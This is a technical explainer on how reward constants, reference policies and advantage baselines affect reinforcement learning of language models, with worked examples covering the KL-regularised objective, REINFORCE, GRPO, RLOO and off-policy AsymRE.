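# Baselines and zero points in AI alignment methods

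## Reference points, and when a constant cancels out

AI alignment methods aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many of them score a system's behaviour during training, and the system shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. The score usually comes from a comparison. A training procedure may score an answer by how far it beats the average answer, penalise a language model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself, or penalise a robot for leaving a room in a different state than if it had stood still. A reference point is what the behaviour or its result is compared with, and it can be a number, a response, a policy or a state of the world.

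The choice of reference point sometimes makes no practical difference. For example, marking an exam from −50 to 50 instead of 0 to 100 doesn't change how the candidates rank. In other cases, a change that looks just as harmless turns the best behaviour into the worst. Telling these cases apart requires a few terms.

### Policies, rewards and episodes

Most of these methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, starts with the example of a thermostat. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given the current temperature. An episode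 is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode, often with later rewards counting for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the randomness in the policy and the world.

Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that the length of an episode is in general random and may depend on what the system does. An episode ends when the system enters a terminal state, after which it collects no more reward.

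A language model is also a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In Lambert's account, the usual way of training one on human feedback simplifies the general case by treating one prompt and one response as a complete episode, giving the whole response a single score, and not discounting, so reward and return are the same number. That number often comes from a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses from human comparisons ("this answer is better than that one"). Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they leave a constant undetermined.

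The last piece of vocabulary is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two policies P and Q facing the same prompt, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y and the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Practitioners often speak of a "KL distance", but it is not a true distance, since swapping P and Q generally changes the answer. It is largest where P puts a lot of probability on responses that are rare under Q. If Q gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a policy that always produces the commonest of them has a divergence of log(1/0.7), about 0.36. A policy that always produces the rarest has a divergence of log(10), about 2.30.

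### What there is to shift

Alignment methods use several kinds of reference point:

- An advantage baseline is a number that the training procedure subtracts from a reward before using it to update the policy. A common choice is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. The difference is the advantage, and its sign decides whether the sampled response becomes more or less likely.
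- A prompt constant is an amount that one can add to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt without changing any preference it predicts.
- Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, or on labels such as thumbs up and thumbs down. Their losses (the quantities that training drives down) can have a zero point of their own, a level that separates responses to encourage from responses to discourage.
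- A system that can end an episode, or decline to answer, needs some score for doing so.
- A reference policy is a model from which the policy in training pays a penalty for departing.
- An impact penalty charges an agent for changing its environment. It compares the actual state of the world with a baseline state, for instance the one that would have followed from a noop, an action that stands for doing nothing.

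For every item on the list, we can ask whether shifting only the reference point changes the learned behaviour. If it does not, the behaviour is invariant to the shift.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this idea precise for rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For anything that can be computed from a reward function, such as the best policy, they group together all the reward functions that give the same output. Invariance therefore depends on the output being considered, and the same shift can leave the best policy unchanged while changing the return that the policy earns. It also follows that not knowing the exact reward function is harmless if every candidate that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

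In the simplest of three cases, the shift cancels exactly. Suppose the thermostat runs for exactly one day, with one step per minute, and a designer replaces the rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1. Every policy's return falls by 1,440, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

A shift can also cancel only on average. Training procedures rarely have access to expected returns, so they adjust the policy a little after each batch of samples, based on the rewards in that batch. Changing the reference point may alter every adjustment, but these changes may average out to zero over enough samples. The direction of training is then right on average, but the reference point still affects how noisy the adjustments are and how far a few lucky samples can push the policy in the wrong direction.

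The reference point may also be part of what the system is optimising, so that shifting it changes the goal. Lambert's other introductory example is a cart that balances a pole. It earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. If 2 is subtracted from each reward, every step of balancing earns -1, and the best policy is to drop the pole as fast as possible. A constant cancels when it changes the total reward of every possible policy by the same amount. This was true for the thermostat because its day has a fixed length, but the cart's episode lasts longer under a better policy, so the subtraction takes more from good policies than from bad ones.

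### The KL-regularised objective

All three answers turn up in one widely used training objective, which also has the merit of an exact solution. Write π for the policy in training, π₀ for the reference policy and r(y) for the reward of response y, and consider a single prompt. The objective is to choose π so as to maximise

(expected reward under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The reference policy π₀ is typically the model as it was before this stage of training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π₀ and leaves less room to increase reward.

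The policy that maximises this objective, call it π₁, is

π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z.

Each response has a weight equal to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Z is the sum of these weights over all responses, and dividing each weight by Z gives probabilities that add up to one.

The proof is short. Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), one can move the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective then becomes −β times the average, under π, of log( π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ). The expression in square brackets is just Z · π₁(y). Taking Z out of the logarithm leaves, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has it,

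objective = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π₁).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π₁. So π₁ is the unique best policy.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus, which gives a more useful intuition. It sets the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, and finds that r(y) − β · log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) must be the same for every response. This quantity is the response's reward minus a penalty for making the response more likely than it was under π₀. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the lower to the higher would improve the objective.

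### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and β is 1. The reference policy mostly produces A, but the reward model scores C highest.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability | New probability if every reward rises by 5 | New probability with a uniform reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
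| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.544 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The products in the fourth column sum to Z, about 1.98, and dividing each by Z gives the new probabilities, which sum to 1 up to rounding error. The new policy has an expected reward of 1.02 and a KL penalty of 0.34, for a total of 0.68. Staying at the reference policy would score 0.40. Always answering C would get the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a total of -0.30. Reward minus the log-ratio is 0.68 for each of A, B and C, as the calculus condition requires.

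Adding 5 to every reward multiplies each product in the fourth column by exp(5), about 148. It multiplies Z by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the division. The maximum of the objective rises from 0.68 to 5.68, but the policy that attains it is the same. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) states that, in general, adding a constant c to the reward multiplies Z by exp(c/β) and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The constant can also differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy under this objective whenever their difference depends only on the prompt, because each prompt has its own Z, which cancels the difference.

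Multiplying the rewards by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the probabilities. Doubling all three rewards gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71, the same as halving β. Adding points to only one response's reward also changes the probabilities. For example, 5 extra points for C alone would give it about 99 per cent of the probability.

Replacing the reference policy, unlike adding a constant to the rewards, changes the solution. If the reference policy were uniform, with a probability of one third for each response, the solution would reduce to what *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) identifies as the softmax of the rewards, where each exponential is divided by the sum of the exponentials. C's share would rise from 0.37 to 0.67 with no change in any reward or in β. Taking logarithms in the formula for π₁ shows why. Up to a constant, log π₁(y)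 is log π₀(y) + r(y)/β, so the reference policy has the same effect as an extra reward of β · log π₀(y). That extra reward is about −0.36 for A and −2.30 for C. Because it differs between responses, it cannot cancel. In the original example it nearly offsets C's two-point lead over A, so the two end up almost equally likely.

In the remaining case, the policy has to reach the solution through samples, and the constant cancels on average. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each of the three responses, the softmax of these numbers gives the probabilities, and the policy starts at the reference policy, where the penalty is zero. The basic update samples a response and moves the numbers in the direction that makes that response more likely, in proportion to its reward. For A's number, that direction is +0.3 (one minus A's probability) when the sample is A, and −0.7 when it is B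 or C.

With the original rewards, drawing A changes nothing, because A's reward is 0. If we add 5 to every reward, each draw of A pushes A's number up by 1.5, and each draw of B or C pushes it down by an extra 3.5. A is drawn 70 per cent of the time, so the average upward push is 0.7 × 1.5 and the average extra downward push is 0.3 × 3.5. Both equal 1.05, so they cancel. Lambert states the general result that adding or subtracting a number that does not depend on the sampled action leaves the expected update unchanged. The added 5 therefore has no effect on the exact solution, but it cancels out of the updates only on average. In a batch of four draws, all four are A about a quarter of the time. The update then makes A more likely, even though it is the lowest-scoring response, because the batch contains no draws of B or C to push it back down.

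## The advantage baseline when a policy learns from its own fresh samples

In the three-response example, adding 5 to every reward left the average update unchanged but made single batches misleading. Subtracting a well-chosen advantage baseline makes single batches more reliable, and most policy-gradient training subtracts one. Its effect is easiest to determine in on-policy training, where every sample comes from the current policy.

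### Why the average update stays the same

The update in that example was REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. With a baseline b, a sampled response y changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y).

Here r(y) − b is the advantage, and moving the parameters along ∇ log π(y) makes y more likely.

To find the average effect of b, multiply each response's push by its probability and add up. Because π(y) · ∇ log π(y) is just ∇π(y), the baseline contributes −b times

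Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so b's contributions to the expected gradient cancel. This argument holds only for samples from π itself. It also requires b to factor out of the sum, so b cannot depend on the sampled response or its reward. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) point out in *LE CRITIQUE* that a baseline may use a reference solution that the policy never sees, or the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards.

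Suppose a policy chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0.7. The two are equally likely at first, and their probabilities again come from a softmax of adjustable numbers. Without a baseline, drawing the worse action raises its number by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and lowers the better action's number by the same amount, so the worse action becomes more likely. Drawing the better action raises its number by 0.5. On average, the better action's number rises by 0.075. With a baseline of 0.85, the advantages are 0.15 and −0.15, so drawing the worse action makes it less likely. The better action's number now rises by 0.075 whichever action is drawn, so the baseline removes the noise without changing the average update.

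### Lower variance is not the whole story

The textbook reason to use a baseline is that it reduces variance without changing the average update. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that this explanation is incomplete. They studied bandits, problems in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of a few actions, or "arms". They trained mainly with natural policy gradient, a variant of REINFORCE that in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so rare actions get large updates.

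Suppose a policy chooses between two arms with rewards of 1 and 0, and picks the better arm with probability p = 0.1. Its only parameter is the log-odds of picking the better arm. With a baseline b, each sample changes this parameter by the step size times (1 − b)/p if the policy picks the better arm, and by the step size times b/(1 − p) if it picks the worse one.

| Baseline | Change when the better arm comes up (1 draw in 10) | Change when the worse arm comes up (9 draws in 10) | Average change |
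|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +20 | −1.1 | +1 |
| 0 | +10 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.1 (the average reward) | +9 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 0.9 (minimum variance) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2.8 | −18 | +3.1 | +1 |

The variance is lowest at b = 1 − p and grows with the square of the distance from there, so baselines of −1 and 2.8 give the same variance but affect learning differently. At −1, each draw makes the drawn arm more likely, so a policy that usually draws the worse arm tends to draw it even more often. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. At 2.8, each draw makes the drawn arm less likely, so the policy keeps trying both arms. With the baseline fixed at −1 and 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the policy settled on the worse arm in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs as the step size increased. The chance of trying the better arm again shrinks so fast that, with positive probability, the policy never does.

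In this two-armed problem, a lower-variance baseline would fix things. With three arms worth 1, 0.7 and 0, even the minimum-variance baseline can fail. It can lie below 0.7, and then drawing the middle arm reinforces it, just as in the two-action example. Chung and colleagues proved that this baseline has a positive chance of leading to the wrong arm, while a different and noisier baseline leads to the best arm with probability one. They also plotted fifteen runs for each of several baselines, starting from a policy that picked the best arm less than 1 per cent of the time. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline ended on the middle arm. Every run with the average reward as baseline reached the best one. (Papers on language models sometimes equate the average reward with the minimum-variance baseline, as Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, do. The table shows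 how far apart the two can be.)

Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy with probability one when the average reward is the baseline and the step size is suitably controlled. After t updates, its shortfall in reward is at most of order 1/t. Without a baseline, the same algorithm has a positive chance of failure whenever all rewards are positive. The update divides by probabilities that may approach zero, so its variance is unbounded with or without the baseline and cannot explain the difference.

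According to Mei and colleagues, the baseline changes how aggressive the updates are. Without one, drawing inferior arms t times in a row shrinks the best arm's probability exponentially in t, fast enough to make permanent failure possible. With the average reward as baseline, an arm's advantage shrinks as the policy favours it, because the average approaches that arm's own reward. The other arms' probabilities then fall no faster than 1/t, slowly enough that the policy tries every arm infinitely often.

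I don't think these theorems predict how language models will behave, because language models train with ordinary gradients. Chung and colleagues proved that ordinary gradients converge in the two-armed problem. But they also saw committal and non-committal behaviour there, so a low baseline probably still tends to reinforce whatever the policy already does, and a high one to discourage it.

### A cliff in the rewards

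Once a policy's samples all earn the same reward, no baseline can indicate how to improve it. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied bidding in repeated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a one-round version, a losing bid earns 0 and a winning bid earns the value of the item minus the bid. The best bid is therefore just above the competitor's, and a slightly oversized update can push the policy's bid below the competitor's, where it earns 0.

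Every bid below the cliff earns 0. Without a baseline, these draws contribute nothing to the update, so the policy stays where it is. With a baseline of, for example, 1, each draw has an advantage of −1 and pushes the policy away from the bid it just made. By the proof above, these pushes average out to zero as long as all the rewards are equal, so they move the policy at random without steering it back above the cliff.

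A baseline is more useful while some bids still win, because it gives the losing bids a negative advantage. In one configuration that Kumar and colleagues tested, a learned baseline made REINFORCE much steadier at one learning rate but did not prevent failures when the learning rate was ten times higher. In another, all three runs at a low learning rate collapsed both with a baseline and without. Capping the size of each update worked better, and every REINFORCE run then kept a high reward with or without a baseline. The simulation was small, with three random seeds per setting, but its results fit Mei and colleagues' emphasis on aggressive updates.

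### The baselines that language models train with

Much reinforcement learning on language models uses tasks with checkable answers, where a response earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The average reward on a prompt is then the policy's pass rate, and the methods differ in how they estimate it.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the standard method, trains a critic, a second network that predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. The critic is often about as large as the language model, and it can give each token its own baseline. If it predicts badly, the updates become noisier, but they stay correct on average as long as training subtracts the critic's prediction from the full final reward.

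GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) drops the critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO's advantages before any rescaling are 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each of the rest. RLOO's are 1 and −0.33.

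The group mean breaks the rule about independence, since it includes the response's own reward. The damage turns out to be trivial. If m is the average reward of the other K − 1 responses, then

r − (r + (K − 1)m)/K = ((K − 1)/K) · (r − m),

so GRPO's advantage is always (K − 1)/K times RLOO's, as Venkatraman and colleagues note. With four responses the factor is 3/4, and a larger step size makes up for it. Both methods give no signal when all the responses earn the same reward, which *BV-Blend* (2026) proves for GRPO. A group with eight failures has the same effect on the policy as a group with eight successes, namely none.

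A method called REINFORCE++ uses less compute by sampling one response per prompt and subtracting the average reward over the whole batch. Suppose half the prompts in a batch have a pass rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The batch-wide mean is about 0.5, so a correct answer to any prompt gets an advantage of about 0.5. Measured against each prompt's own pass rate, it would get 0.1 on the easy prompts and 0.9 on the hard ones. Subtracting the batch-wide mean changes the average update only by a factor close to one, but the mean is a crude estimate of each prompt's pass rate. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined rewards from across the batch with pass rates measured before training. Its estimate had 69 per cent less squared error than the batch-wide mean and was also more accurate than the mean of eight responses.

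Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of the pass rate for each prompt and give older results less weight as the policy changes. With Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, their method beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five mathematics benchmarks. The method also changes which prompts the policy trains on and how the advantages are scaled, so the baseline may not account for all of the gain.

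Venkatraman and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that the choice of baseline matters in practice. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different baselines and otherwise matched settings, though with only two or three runs per condition. An ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles but did slightly worse at predicting what programs do. A critic that also saw the reference answer, or the other responses to the prompt, did best on every task. None of these baselines changes the average direction of training, so the gains must come from less noisy individual updates.

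### Dividing by the spread

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This rescales the advantage rather than shifting it, so its effect does not cancel in the expected gradient.

For right-or-wrong rewards and a pass rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, calculate that a prompt's weight in the update is p(1 − p) without dividing by the standard deviation and √(p(1 − p)) with the division. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 therefore gets 36 per cent of the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5 without the division and 60 per cent with it, so the division makes very hard and very easy prompts count for more. For large groups, dividing means maximising the sum of 2 · arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the sum of p, since the derivative of 2 · arcsin(√p)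 is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The division therefore changes the goal of training, though perhaps not by much.

Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the size of the differences within a group. Suppose the reward for a program is the fraction of tests it passes. In a group that earns 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, the best program gets an advantage of 1.73 after the division, the same as in a group that earns 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) offers this as a plausible reason why partial credit sped up early training more under GRPO than under RLOO, which doesn't divide. The early gain did not last. Under RLOO, the final model solved 40.8 per cent of problems at the first attempt with partial credit and 41.0 per cent with all-or-nothing rewards.

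### The best of several failures

When rewards have more than two levels, a relative baseline can also give a failed response a positive advantage. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two candidate answers is correct. The model received a reward of 1 or 0.5 for a right verdict and −1 or −2 for a failed one. Suppose four verdicts receive −2, −2, −2 and −1. The group mean is −1.75, so the last verdict gets an advantage of +0.75, and training makes this failed verdict more likely. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18 per cent of all responses were failures with a positive advantage.

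CoRPO (Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization) uses the group mean or a correctness threshold as the baseline, whichever is larger. The threshold here is 0, so the four verdicts get advantages of −2, −2, −2 and −1, and none of them is reinforced. In a group that earns 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −1, the mean of 0.25 is above the threshold, so CoRPO uses the same baseline as GRPO.

This guarantee holds for single samples but not for the average update. If a policy only ever earns −2 or −1, CoRPO's baseline is always 0, so the unbiasedness proof applies. On average the policy still shifts towards the −1 responses, as it would with any other constant baseline, because training pushes the −2 responses down twice as hard. A designer who doesn't want the policy to prefer the milder failure has to give both failures the same reward. CoRPO does change the individual update, which lowers the probability of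 every failure in the group and spreads the freed probability over responses the policy did not draw, some of which may be right.

CoRPO's model did slightly better than GRPO's on the subject it was not trained on, but its losses on the training subject were at least as large. After training on coding problems, it was right on 61.7 per cent of maths problems, against 60.2 for GRPO, but scored 65.5 on coding, against 67.1. After training on maths, it scored 47.2 on coding, against 47.0, and 61.5 on maths, against 63.0. Garg and colleagues emphasise the better transfer to the other subject.

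### Baselines of 0 and 1

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group mean with a quantile of the group's rewards, such as the median. When every reward is 0 or 1, the baseline is also 0 or 1. At the default setting, it is 0 if at most 60 per cent of the responses are right and 1 if more are. In a group of eight with two right answers, training reinforces those two, and the six failures have zero advantage. If seven are right, only the one failure has a nonzero advantage, and training penalises it. Overall, about 80 per cent of responses have an advantage of exactly zero.

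The baseline is chosen to control entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over responses. If entropy collapses, the policy keeps giving the same few answers and stops exploring, and if it explodes, the answers become too random to learn from. Wu and colleagues argue that a higher baseline always increases entropy, so a baseline of 0 guards against explosion on hard prompts and a baseline of 1 guards against collapse on easy ones.

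However, their proof omits a term. It assumes that each response's logit changes by the response's probability times its advantage, but for a softmax policy, the exact average update also subtracts the response's probability times the *average* advantage. Including this term cancels the baseline b, as the unbiasedness proof requires, so to first order the average update has the same effect on entropy at every baseline.

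Any real effect must then come from something the average leaves out, such as random variation in single batches, the reuse of samples over several updates, or clipping, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. One of Wu and colleagues' experiments gives some evidence that clipping is involved. Most of the benefit came from ignoring failures on hard prompts when the upper limit was loose, but ignoring successes on easy prompts mattered more when the limit was tighter.

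The results are good but uneven. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the switch raised first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 39.7 to 48.2 per cent, and on the 2025 AIME from 32.7 to 34.9. Adding it to a training recipe with a different entropy control barely changed the 2024 score (44.9 to 44.7).

### Learning only from successes or only from failures

If rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a policy learns only from its successes when the baseline is 0 on every prompt, and only from its failures when it is 1. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its main measure was Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on failures alone raised Pass@k at nearly every k up to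 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training on successes alone raised Pass@1 but lowered Pass@k for k above 8. Entropy stayed close to its original level in the failures-only runs and dropped quickly in the successes-only runs.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues later ran a similar test on science questions in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They fixed GRPO's baseline at 0 or 1 and trained on either 8 or 1,024 examples. In both cases, Pass@1 was about the same as with the ordinary group mean.

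Rahman and colleagues' result agrees better with theory. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, the successes-only loss is minus the pass rate, and the failures-only loss is the failure rate. The two losses always differ by 1, so their gradients are identical.

Suppose a policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5 and two different right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Averaged over all draws, successes-only and failures-only training both raise the right answers' logits by 0.15 and 0.10 and lower the wrong answer's by 0.25, but the updates from individual draws differ. Under successes-only training, drawing one right answer lowers the other's logit, so whichever is drawn first gets a lead. Under failures-only training, drawing the wrong answer raises both right answers' logits in proportion to their current probabilities. This matches the committal and non-committal behaviour in the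 bandits and would explain why the successes-only model lost its variety.

The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem. Zhu and colleagues found the big differences at large k, and their failures-only model had a Pass@1 comparable to the other methods. Rahman and colleagues based their comparison on Pass@1, which would barely reflect a loss of variety. The subjects also differ, and a model with extensive mathematical pretraining may have more good alternatives to receive the freed probability.

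Decugis and colleagues give another reason not to weight failures too heavily. They trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming problems and varied the weight on failed answers. When the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, changing this weight shifts the baseline, because a weight of w on successes and −v on failures equals (w + v) · (r − v/(w + v)). At a pass rate of one half, doubling the weight on failures moves the baseline from 0.5 to 0.67 and makes the steps larger. Extra weight on failures kept entropy high and sped up early learning, but later the reward declined, Pass@100 fell, and plain GRPO caught up. High entropy therefore did not guarantee a lasting variety of correct answers. The change in the output layer's weights had become stuck in essentially a single direction, which Decugis and colleagues attribute to failed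 answers having little in common with one another.

The two studies also differ in procedure, and this difference may matter most. Rahman and colleagues trained strictly on-policy. Zhu and colleagues collected responses to 1,024 prompts at a time and then updated the model in mini-batches of 256, which implies four updates per collection. Only the first update used samples from the current policy, so the proof that the baseline cancels did not cover the other three. Repeating Zhu and colleagues' comparison with fresh samples for every update, and measuring Pass@k at large k, would show how much of the benefit of learning from failures remains.

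## The advantage baseline on old or borrowed samples

Much language-model training is off-policy to some degree, as Zhu and colleagues' was. Responses vary widely in length, so generating them in small batches leaves processors idle while the longest ones finish. Developers therefore generate large batches and make many updates from each. For example, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) made 16 updates per batch in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*. Other systems generate and train at the same time, so the policy has already changed when a sample reaches the trainer. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) add in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can take minutes or hours to arrive when a model writes code, acts on the web or depends on human feedback. Developers may also want to reuse samples that were hard to obtain, or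 borrow some from another model.

The behaviour policy, written μ here, is the policy that produced the samples. If training applies the REINFORCE update to μ's samples without correction, the baseline affects what the policy being trained learns.

### What the baseline adds to the update

The average update now weights each response by μ instead of π:

Σ μ(y) · (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y).

The baseline contributes −b · Σ μ(y) · ∇ log π(y). In on-policy training this sum is zero, because the gradients are weighted by π's own probabilities. When they are weighted by μ's, the sum is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on μ's responses would move the model, making all of them more likely, right or wrong. A negative baseline therefore pushes the model to imitate the behaviour policy, and a positive one pushes the model away from it. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered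 Off-Policy REINFORCE*, prove that the loss behind this update contains the term −b · KL(μ ‖ π). *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise rewrites the loss with a lowered baseline as the REINFORCE loss plus a term for imitating an older version of the model.

For a softmax policy, the baseline changes a response's logit by −b · (μ(y) − π(y)) on average. Right after sampling from the current policy, π equals μ, so the change is zero. If a few updates then make the response less likely than it was under μ, a positive baseline makes it less likely still, and the effect grows as the gap widens. A negative baseline instead moves the response back towards its old probability.

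### Where training comes to rest

Averaging the whole update over μ's samples gives

average change in y's logit = μ(y) · (r(y) − b) − π(y) · (V − b),

where V is the behaviour policy's average reward. Training comes to rest when this change is zero for every response, which happens at

π(y) = μ(y) · (r(y) − b) / (V − b).

If the baseline b is below every reward, a response's final probability is proportional to how often the behaviour policy produced it multiplied by how far its reward exceeds b. These products are all positive, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities that add up to one.

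Suppose a behaviour policy chooses equally often between two actions with rewards 1 and 0. With a baseline of b = −1, the rewards exceed it by 2 and 1, so the final policy chooses the better action with probability 2/3. With b = −0.1, the rewards exceed it by 1.1 and 0.1, and the probability rises to about 0.92. With either baseline, on-policy training would move towards always choosing the better action.

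Lowering the baseline by 1 has the same effect as adding 1 to every reward. So without a baseline, changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to 2 and 1 turns a policy that always chooses the better action into one that chooses it two thirds of the time.

If b is above some of the rewards, the formula gives negative values and needs a correction. Arnal and colleagues show that, as long as b is below V, the correction subtracts the same amount from every μ(y) · (r(y) − b) and replaces negative results with zero, where the amount is chosen so that the probabilities still add up to one. The table applies this to three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The behaviour policy produces them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, so V is 0.35.

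| Baseline | Final probability of A | Final probability of B | Final probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Raising the baseline b helps up to 0, because it removes response A. Raising it above 0 does harm, because C is the best response but is rare in the samples. C disappears when b is 0.25 or higher.

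### The threshold at the average reward

Arnal and colleagues call this algorithm AsymRE, for Asymmetric REINFORCE, and prove that its behaviour changes abruptly when b reaches V. When b is below V, the final policy doesn't depend on where training started, and its expected reward is at least as high as the behaviour policy's. In this range, the term −π(y) · (V − b) slows a response's growth as it becomes more likely. When b equals V, that term vanishes, so the logits keep moving apart and, barring ties, the probability concentrates on the response with the largest μ(y) · (r(y) − V). When b is above V, the term changes sign and reinforces responses that are already likely, so the outcome depends on the starting point and can be worse than the behaviour policy.

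In practice, training alternates between sampling and updating, and each round's final policy supplies the next round's samples. With b below V, the average reward never falls from one round to the next, but the policy reaches the best possible reward only if b is also below a second, lower threshold, which is 0.25 in the table. With a baseline of 0.2, C would take over in later rounds, but with 0.3 it disappears permanently in the first round.

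A very low baseline b is safe but makes learning slow. With rewards of 1 and 0, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by (1 − b)/(−b). This factor is 11 for b = −0.1, 2 for b = −1 and 1.1 for b = −10.

Arnal and colleagues tested the theory on a bandit with 100 arms, with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy's average reward was about 0.54. After one round, rewards tended to improve as the baseline rose towards that value, but none exceeded about 0.89, while the best arm's reward was 0.999. At the threshold, the number of arms in use suddenly dropped to one. After 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 had led to lower rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less. Runs with baselines at or above the threshold stayed stuck on the arm they first settled on.

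Arnal and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school problems. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1, and the behaviour policy stayed fixed for 250 updates at a time. The baseline was the mean reward of eight responses plus a shift δ, which they varied between −0.5 and 0.3 for Llama. Training accuracy tended to rise as δ approached 0 from below, and test accuracy showed the same trend more weakly. Both collapsed when δ was 0 or higher, and the collapse came sooner for larger shifts. In a separate comparison, all seven Llama runs with δ = 0 collapsed, while seven with δ = −0.1 were more stable. With δ = −0.1, AsymRE also learned faster than GRPO and reached a higher test accuracy.

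A shift of −0.1 is small, turning advantages of 1 and −1 into 1.1 and −0.9 on a prompt with a pass rate of one half. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes that, with right-or-wrong rewards, AsymRE is closely related to scaling down the weight on failures.

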